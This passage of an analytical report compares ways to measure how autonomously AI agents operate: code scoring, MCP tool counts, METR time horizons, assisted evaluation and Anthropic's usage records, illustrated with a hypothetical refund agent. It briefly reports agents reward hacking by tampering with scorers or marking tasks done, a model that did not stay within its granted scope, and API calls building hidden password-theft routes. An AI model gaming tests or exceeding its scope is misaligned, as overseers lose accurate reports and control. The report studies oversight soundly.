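For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. This makes sense for a catalogue concerned with risk, because some customers will build that agent, but the rating is a poor guide to what most customers build.

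HubSpot Breeze, a platform for automating business tasks, turns approval on by default when a customer creates an agent. The customer can also have the agent start automatically when data changes and work in the background without approval, and Breeze's L5 rating is based on that setup. Claude Code's rating ranges from L1, when it only plans, to L4, when the user turns on auto-approve. This range is accurate, but it doesn't show how many users turn on auto-approve.

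The same problem would arise with the refund agent. Suppose the shop bought it from a vendor, who states in the help pages that every refund needs approval by default. The shop can waive approval for refunds below a limit it sets, or switch off both approvals and the agent's questions to staff. Employees can follow refunds on a live list. The vendor mentions no way to stop the agent.

An assessor using the method of Staufer and colleagues would rate the deployed agent L5, since a customer can easily remove every point at which it involves a person. The assessor would also write "None found" under stop controls. Both entries would be correct but would mislead someone judging this particular shop. The shop's 100-dollar limit makes its agent L4, and the employee has a pause button that the vendor never documented. The agent may settle none of the month's 200 refund requests alone under the vendor's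 default, 150 under the shop's limit, and all 200 in the configuration that the assessor rated.

### Scoring the code

Code can fill some of these gaps. Cihon and colleagues inspect an agent's orchestration code, the software that routes a model's inputs and outputs, without running the agent. They tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored each on five attributes. Actions and environment determine an application's impact, while orchestration, human involvement and observability determine how far people can oversee it. The last column of the table shows how many applications received a lower, middle or higher autonomy score.

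| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container, which keeps the agent from directly altering the machine it runs on | The internet and the machine itself | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
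| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

For each attribute, the rater searches the code for particular settings. For example, "human_input_mode" can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to lower, middle and higher autonomy. The rater also has to notice missing settings, because an application gets the highest score for actions unless its developer has explicitly turned off code execution.

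Separate scores preserve differences that a single level would hide. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, can run any code with access to the internet and its own machine, but always consults the user. AutoTx, another of the ten, never consults the user, though it has only specific tools and runs in a container. It would be hard to say which has more autonomy overall. The scores suggest checking whether GPT-Academic's users read what they approve and whether AutoTx's tools can do any damage.

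Most of the developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who write a framework strongly influence how closely others supervise the products built with it. The exception was Composio, whose developers consistently overrode AutoGen's default of running code inside a container so that agents could run code outside it. Anyone who had rated Composio from AutoGen's documentation would have got its environment wrong.

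Three researchers scored the applications and agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human in the loop, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Actions are hard to score because developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so a search of AutoGen's settings will miss some of what an application can do. This is a serious weakness because the range of actions available to an agent largely determines how much harm it could cause.

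Some of the agreed scores are also puzzling. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that work without human involvement. Under their own rule, such a mix should get a middle score, but they score GraphRAG as always consulting the user and Dream Team as never doing so.

The settings can also be weaker than their names suggest. With "always", an agent asks for human input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. A container keeps the agent from altering the machine it runs on, but by default gives it access to the internet.

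### The refund agent's code

Suppose that the vendor built the refund agent with AutoGen and lets an assessor read the code.

| Attribute | What the assessor finds | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Three tools, to look up an order, issue a refund and send a reply | Middle |
| Environment | A container with internet access | Middle |
| Orchestration | At most 12 exchanges per email | Middle |
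| Human in the loop | "human_input_mode" is "never", but the refund tool holds any amount above a stored limit | Higher from the setting alone, middle once the assessor has read the refund tool |
| Observability | A live list for employees | Lower |

The human-in-the-loop score depends on how much of the documents and code the assessor reads. An assessor who searched only for AutoGen's setting would conclude that nobody approves refunds. The environment score is correct but not very relevant, because the container protects the vendor's computers, but refunds go through a payment company.

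An assessor could make a larger error if the shop has changed a default. The limit in the vendor's code is zero, so by default an employee approves every refund. The shop has raised the limit to 100 dollars in its account settings, which are not part of the code. An assessor who read only the code would think the shop much stricter than it is, so the assessor also needs a dated copy of the live settings. Even then, the scores are too coarse to show the size of the limit, since raising it from 100 to 5,000 dollars would change none of them.

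Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code cannot show behaviour that emerges only in use, how an agent adjusts to its users, or how its actions change its surroundings. They also leave out the competence of the intended users. In the shop's case, the code would not show that the employee goes home at six, or whether she reads the refunds she approves. It also would not show that the agent passed her 30 unclear requests in a month, because that number depends on which requests the model treats as unclear.

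### Counting tools

A list of an agent's tools is often easier to get than its code. Many developers publish tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as one that reads a calendar and another that adds events to it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and used a language model to sort them by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human validators agreed with the model's classification for 81 per cent of the tools they checked.

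Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated usage between November 2024 and February 2026. They make up only 36 per cent of published tools, so the rise reflects which tools people download.

Stein could not observe tool calls and used server downloads as a substitute. Two software registries had download figures for 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. The estimate treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool that reads files and three that edit them, each download adds one use to perception and three to action, even if the agent only reads files.

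This matters because a few servers account for most of the downloads. On one registry, 13 servers had 79 per cent of them, so the 65 per cent may partly reflect how many action tools the developers of a few popular servers bundled together. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, so a download from 2024 can count towards tools that the developer added later. The download counts leave out the ready-made connectors in chatbots and many remotely hosted servers. Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

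Even the starting share varies slightly. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, gives it as 24 per cent in one caption. The rise is large enough that its direction is probably right, but the exact shares are much less reliable.

For *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), the AI company Cohere collected a larger set of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers from seven directories in May 2026. Stein found that 67 per cent of tools were for software development and other IT work. Cohere found a similar concentration, though only among the tools it could match to an occupation. Its count does not measure use or distinguish tools that read from tools that act, so it cannot confirm or contradict the rise in action tools.

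Cohere also asked whether each tool carries out a whole task from the US government's database of occupations, and found that only 2.6 per cent do. The test excludes tools that only inform a user or that handle one step of a process a person still coordinates. An action tool may therefore do very little by itself, with a person deciding what happens before and after. The figure is not directly comparable with Stein's 65 per cent, because it describes what developers have published and not what people download. Both counts also miss the unpublished tools that companies build for their own use.

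### Power to act

Stein states that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. A list of tools still shows an assessor which actions need a rule about approval. The list is most useful when the tools are narrow. A tool that issues refunds has an obvious purpose and risks, but a tool that controls a web browser could be used for almost anything. If the shop gave its agent a browser and the right passwords, the agent could change stock records in the warehouse system, but the list would have only one new entry. General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads in Stein's data, so tool lists are becoming less informative.

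Stein's scale for payment tools is supposed to grade "payment autonomy", but its levels describe what a tool has the power to do. Level 0 means no payment function, level 1 viewing payment information, and level 2 creating a payment request. At level 3 a tool pays through a third party such as PayPal, and at level 4 it pays directly, as with cryptocurrency. None of the levels specifies whether a person has to approve the payment. The refund tool is at level 3 if the money goes through a payment company, whether the shop requires approval for every refund, for those above 100 dollars, or for none. The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which gives financial regulators good reason to look more closely.

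## Testing what a system can do without help

Settings, code and tool lists show what an agent can access and what it may do without asking, but not whether it would do the work correctly. Testing that requires giving the agent tasks and counting how many it completes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs the best-known tests of this kind and reports the results as time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. People often mistake it for the time an agent can safely run by itself because it is expressed in minutes or hours.

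### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' relevant experience on average, according to its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one expert two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

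METR then connects a model to software that gives it tools, adjusts this setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each test task. Nobody helps the agent during a run, and each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the agent can process. A program can check whether the agent succeeded on most tasks. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the scoring program.

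The last step is to fit a curve to the decline in success as tasks get longer. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve is a logistic regression that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50 and 80 per cent.

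### What a higher success rate costs

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human minutes, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, as it should be.

A hypothetical model with h = 320 minutes and b = 0.6 reaches p = 0.8 when (t/h)^b = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. This gives t = 320 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 32 minutes. So a model that completes half of the tasks lasting 320 minutes reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 32 minutes. The other rows below use the same formula.

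| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 320 minutes |
| 80 per cent | 32 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 8 minutes |
| 95 per cent | 2.4 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 9 seconds |

If the steepness, b, were 1 instead of 0.6, the 50 per cent horizon would still be 320 minutes, but the 80 per cent horizon would be 80 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50 per cent horizon but differ greatly in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

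The bottom rows of the table extend the curve further than real data would support. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low bar and that a graph built on it does not address reliability at all. This is a fair objection for deployment, because a shop would not keep an agent that got half its refunds wrong.

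An agent with a 50 per cent success rate across a set of tasks can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, but the horizon does not identify them.

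### The latest values

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for the first four models in this table. The last two come from later in 2026.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
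| Claude Mythos Preview | Estimated May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Estimated November 2026 | About a work week, according to press reports |

Recent values are much less certain than early ones. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR needs tasks that a model can't solve in order to locate the point where the model starts to fail. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

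Small analytical decisions also have larger effects when few hard tasks are left. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, and older models' by less.

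The measured time horizon also depends on how testers score runs in which the model cheats, so METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that in 100 runs on eight-hour tasks, an agent succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 40 per cent if it counts as failure, and 50 per cent if the tester discards the runs with cheating. The same behaviour would therefore give a 50 per cent time horizon above, below or exactly at eight hours, respectively. For judging a deployment, counting cheating as failure seems right, since a customer receives no money if the agent only marks a refund as paid.

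METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November 2026 results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take humans far longer than any in the original set. The "work week" figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes both it and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months to the news site The Information. Because the "work week" figure does not come directly from METR's data, it is safer to treat it as an order of magnitude.

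Even a perfectly fitted curve would depend on the human times used to fit it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with more realistic uncertainty about those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR suspects instead that its horizons are too high, because its testers lack the background knowledge an employee would have and so probably take longer. The trend is therefore much better established than the horizon of any one model.

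### Difficulty, running time and permission

A horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes humans. METR states that a horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so an agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

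An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon if the work consists of short, separate tasks. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, if an employee needs four minutes to settle a refund request, a shop's 200 requests in a month are 200 four-minute tasks, not one task of more than 13 hours. An agent with a ten-minute horizon could work through them for weeks without anyone present, although it would get many wrong. The duration of a turn in a product's usage records is therefore not comparable with a horizon.

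A horizon also does not depend on permission. In METR's tests, no one has to approve what the agent does, so the result reflects its capacity to work alone. If the shop lowered its approval limit from 100 dollars to zero, an employee would have to approve every refund, but the model's horizon would stay the same. A long horizon may be a reason to grant an agent more autonomy, but it does not show that anyone has done so.

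Tests in 2026 also check whether agents stay within the scope people have given them. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within scope. OpenAI has since released a successor, and TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews its safety documentation.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledged in its original paper. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Refund work differs on nearly all of these points. Customers argue, the money is limited, and the shop may never recover a refund the agent sends to the wrong person.

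Witkin also criticises the small and unrepresentative group of human testers, and concludes that it is hard to draw substantive conclusions from the benchmark. This conclusion goes too far, because a model that completes longer tasks than its predecessor on the same test has improved at something. But the horizon for software tasks may be a poor guide to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar rates of growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

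*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to the refund agent's work. Models had to complete 150 customer-support tasks without help in a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets. Experts in such work wrote the tasks, which included counting the refunds in a given month and finding out why a customer's processor did not suit the motherboard he had ordered. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 per cent of the tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about six hours, yet many of these tasks would probably take an employee only minutes.

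The failures were often small misunderstandings. Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled it as one word, and reported that the shop did not stock it. When GPT-5 had to identify support tickets about returns, it missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase, although the parent mentioned that the package had arrived. These models are now out of date, and newer ones would presumably do better. But a refund agent could make either mistake, and a test on software tasks might never reveal it.

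Software research has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same steepness as the invented model above would complete about 83 per cent of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, since the steepness is invented and OpenAI's researchers may use several models, but the difference is large.

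In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such company data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can accomplish. The evidence supports him on present capabilities, at least inside OpenAI, but it is weaker on future ones because OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months. Success rates also varied widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

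Some of METR's new tasks require judgement, and the models did poorly on these. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A buyer whose work involves such judgement should give a published horizon little weight and test the agent on past cases. The shop, for example, could replay old refund requests with the payment tool disconnected.

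### Adding help round by round

A test without help shows how often an agent fails, but not how much human involvement would prevent the failures. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure this. The agent works through a set of tasks with a user on standby, who may be a person or another AI system. The tester sets a pass mark, and the user gives no help in the first round. An agent that passes this round counts as L5, the level at which the user only observes. If it fails, the user acts as an L4 user would in the next round, for example by approving or rejecting proposed actions. The round after that adds the advice typical of L3, and so on down the scale. The user logs every involvement, and the tester uses the log to assign the level at which the agent first passed.

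The refund agent would pass easily on ordinary requests, since it settled 190 of 200 correctly when a tester switched off its limit. Suppose the shop also wants it to handle warranty disputes. A tester takes 100 old disputes with known outcomes, treats them as a single test and sets T at 80 per cent.

| Round | What the employee may do | Disputes settled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| L5 | Nothing | 55 |
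| L4 | Approve or reject each proposed outcome | 70 |
| L3 | Also answer questions and give advice | 84 |

With approvals, the employee rejects some wrong outcomes and the agent tries again, which corrects 15 of its 45 errors. With advice, the agent can also ask how the shop treats a kettle that the customer dropped. The agent passes in that round, so its level for warranty disputes is L3.

This level depends heavily on the pass mark. The same results would make the agent L4 if T were 70 per cent and L5 if it were 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, the tester would have to go on to L2. With only 100 disputes, the margin of error around 84 per cent is also about seven points in each direction, so another 100 might have put the agent below the pass mark. The level also partly reflects the employee, since a careful one will catch more errors than a hurried one.

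The procedure is expensive because an L1 agent has to go through all five rounds. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then adding or removing help depending on the result. If the shop started at L4, it would see 70 per cent, add advice and finish after two rounds.

Feng and colleagues sketch this proposal but give no results. Lassiter and Bent describe it in their 2026 survey of agent evaluation but mention no attempt to carry it out. Perhaps nobody has tried it, although a survey could easily miss a small trial or one that a company kept private.

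### Needing help and asking for it

Feng and colleagues' test seems to measure capability with a helper added, even though they hold that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability and that capability benchmarks therefore cannot measure it. Suppose the shop switches to a better model but keeps every setting the same, including the instruction to ask an employee about unclear policies. If the new model settles 82 disputes correctly in the first round, the agent rises from L3 to L5, although nobody has changed when it is supposed to involve people.

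Suppose the shop instead keeps the old model but stops it from asking questions or waiting for approval. The agent still settles 55 disputes correctly on its own, but the employee can now help only by taking over the work. The test would put the agent at L2 or L1, even though it involves people less than before and is therefore more autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition.

Part of the problem is that Feng and colleagues describe the test's aim in two ways. In one place they say it should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", and in another the minimum involvement "needed" for the agent to pass. These can differ, because an agent may not request help it needs, or may request help it doesn't need. The agent's design affects the result if the agent stops to wait for an answer, because no answer comes in the first round and the task fails. If the agent continues without one,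 the first round measures only whether it was right. The objection therefore applies to the procedure as written, but not to the idea of testing an agent with a user present.

Feng and colleagues want to base certificates of maximum autonomy on such evidence. However, an L3 result shows that the agent performs well enough when it gets advice, not that it will wait for advice before it acts.

A better version of the test would record when the agent asks for help separately from when it needs help. The tester would run the disputes once with the employee available throughout, log every question, and compare the log with the results of the run without help. Suppose the agent asks about 40 of the 100 disputes. It got 15 of these right without help, so those questions were unnecessary, and the other 25 prevented errors. Of the 60 disputes it did not ask about, it got 20 wrong without help, and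 the employee's approvals catch only 4 of these, which leaves the 16 errors in the L3 round.

The human intervention rate, a metric listed by Lassiter and Bent, would not single out those 16 disputes. It counts manual approvals as well as corrections, so a wrong outcome that the employee approved is counted the same way as a right one. These are the disputes the shop most needs to know about before it relies on the agent to ask for help, because the agent raised no question about them and the employee missed the mistake.

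## Measuring autonomy from usage records

A deployed agent's usage records show what it did, when it stopped and often who stopped it. They are the most direct evidence of how much autonomy it exercised, but they are easy to misread. The same month of work can look closely supervised or almost unsupervised, depending on what an analyst counts.

The most detailed public analysis is probably Anthropic's February 2026 study, which uses two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can link a user's requests and follow a session from beginning to end. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their products. These calls come from thousands of customers, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same piece of work, so it judged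 each call separately, using the preceding instructions and conversation as context.

Claude supplied many of the labels, such as how complex a task was or whether a person was involved. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. The records cover late 2025 and early 2026. Newer models and products have probably changed the numbers since, but the methods and the ways they can mislead are less out of date.

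### How long the agent runs

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code and found a median of about 45 seconds. Over several months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The study's headline finding, that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer, applied only to the longest turns. Anthropic tracks the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds. This rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January, before the study appeared.

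The decline may have little to do with how people supervised the agent. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. New users can change this measure a lot. Suppose 100 of 100,000 turns last longer than 45 minutes, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes. If new users add 100,000 short turns, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long, and the percentile falls even though the earlier users behave as before.

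The model's speed also affects the length of a turn. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode, with no change in supervision. A program that hangs makes a turn longer, even though the agent makes no progress during the wait.

Turn length would be an almost useless measure of the refund agent's autonomy. The agent might take half a minute to settle the cracked kettle case, and it would take just as long if the shop raised the approval limit from 100 dollars to 5,000. Turn length is informative only where tasks are long enough to give a person some reason to step in.

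### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions run on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as users steadily coming to trust the tool, but adds that some may be adjusting a strict default to suit their preferences.

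The users at the two ends of this curve may also have differed from the start. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the first week, and people who disliked the agent would have stopped using it long before reaching that point. To show that individuals become more trusting, an analyst would have to follow the same users over time. In another study, Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of activity, such as fixing something broken or testing code. Comparing auto-approval rates within each kind would show whether experienced users trust the agent more or have just moved on to different work.

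Experienced users also interrupt more. People with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. According to Anthropic, beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the two averages don't establish it. Even after 750 sessions, users may still manually approve actions in more than half of their sessions, and the extra interruptions could come mostly from those. A high interruption rate within auto-approved sessions would be much better evidence that people who stop approving actions keep watching. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more input however they are supervised.

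The interruption rate is a poor measure of how many errors people catch, because users interrupt for other reasons too. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32 per cent as the user supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent as responses to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7 per cent as cases where the user had received enough help to continue alone.

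Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and these questions increase faster than user interruptions as tasks get more complex. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

Some of Claude's reasons for stopping suggest uncertainty more than others. In 35 per cent of the stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. But in 12 per cent it lacked a password or some other form of access, so it would have had to ask even if it was certain how to proceed. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which it plans before acting, may affect how often it asks.

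### Scores for risk and autonomy

For the API sample, Anthropic had Claude score the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster. Some of the clusters are listed below.

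| What the agent was doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden routes for stealing software passwords, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
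| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking at intervals that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most calls were low-risk, and few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. But Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score and recommends using the scores only to compare actions with one another.

Even some of the comparisons are strange. For example, trading cryptocurrency without supervision has a much lower risk score than fixing bugs on a website. This may be because Claude classified some of the trades as simulations, and Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone executed them. Anthropic also believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations, so the most alarming row of the table may describe tests rather than real use.

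The autonomy scores seem to reflect the absence of a person more than the agent's freedom to choose. An agent that sends meeting reminders scores 7.6, although it may have almost nothing to decide. Its job is similar to that of a script that refunds returned orders at two every morning.

Averaging also hides the rare high-risk calls that a safety assessor would most want to see. A cluster with a mean risk of 2 could contain a few calls that Claude scored at 9. Anthropic also leaves out any cluster with too few calls or customers, so a single firm doing something dangerous in an unusual way would not appear.

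### How many calls involve a person

Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of tool calls have a human in the loop in some way. The share is 87 per cent on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Calls with no human involvement are about two and a half times as common on complex tasks. One explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. Another is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who approve fewer steps.

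These percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes found human involvement in calls where there was none. When it found no involvement, manual checks nearly always agreed. A transcript can contain the words of a person who is not steering the agent, for example when the agent moderates someone's comment. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds. The same mistake could occur with the refund agent, since every case begins with an email from a customer who does not supervise it.

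The study's second upper bound, 80 per cent, is harder to interpret because it is described in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of calls from agents that appear to have at least one safeguard, which may be a human approval step or only a restriction on what the agent can access. A footnote calls it an upper bound on calls with "direct human oversight". Both can be true, but the footnote's bound is looser than it needs to be. Direct oversight requires a human in the loop, so if the 73 per cent figure is itself an upper bound, direct oversight can't exceed it, and at least seven of the 80 percentage points must come from agents with a safeguard but no human involvement. Quoting 80 per cent as the share of actions that people oversee therefore counts restricted permissions as supervision.

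The 73 per cent is an upper bound only on the human involvement that Claude could detect in the transcript. The true share could be higher, because a customer's employees may review the agent's work afterwards in a system that Anthropic cannot observe. The known labelling error makes the estimate too high, while any unseen reviews would make it too low by an unknown amount.

Sampling by tool call gives the most weight to the busiest agents. If one firm makes 910 calls, all with an employee involved, and nine other firms make ten calls each with nobody involved, then a person is involved in 91 per cent of the calls but at only one firm in ten. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of its sample and customer service for a few per cent at most, so the shop's owner can learn little from the 73 per cent figure about how other shops supervise their agents.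 The sample also covers only Claude, and firms that build on other companies' models may supervise them differently.

### Whether models could handle more

Anthropic infers from these records that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It argues this partly from the smooth growth of the longest turns across model releases, since their length should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined it. But sudden gains in capability could also produce a smooth curve, because the chart shows a seven-day average and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. Longer turns also don't show that the agent did the work well.

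Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that the staff lost little by intervening less, but it doesn't show that they could have intervened even less. The records would look the same if the staff had relaxed their supervision exactly as fast as the models improved, in which case there would be no overhang. The evidence is also limited because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the developer's employees are not typical users.

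Anthropic also compares the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasts about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and takes the gap as a further sign of an overhang. Yet in a footnote to the same study, Anthropic says it is not trying to reason across the two measures. The position in the footnote is sounder, since most turns are probably short because the user asked for something small.

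A more direct test would be to rerun requests on which people had approved or corrected the agent, this time without help, and compare the results. The shop's replay without the approval limit was roughly such a test. It showed a kind of overhang, but whether the shop should use it depends on what the agent's ten errors would cost. Anthropic's inference may well be right for routine programming, where users can run the code to see whether it works. Its records are much weaker evidence about law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

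### Research work inside the laboratories

Data on long research tasks give some reason to doubt that people limit agents' autonomy more than they need to. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on how its own researchers used coding agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially as tasks become more complex.

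An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may well be the tasks that are hardest to supervise. The figure also doesn't distinguish between passing remarks and interventions that rescued the work. It shows that people stayed involved in most of the long tasks that succeeded, but not how many of those tasks would have failed without them.

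OpenAI also compared how long agents ran with how long people worked. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. A researcher with three agents running at once cannot watch each of them continuously. But the ratio doesn't measure how much she supervises, since she may check every result carefully after the agents finish.

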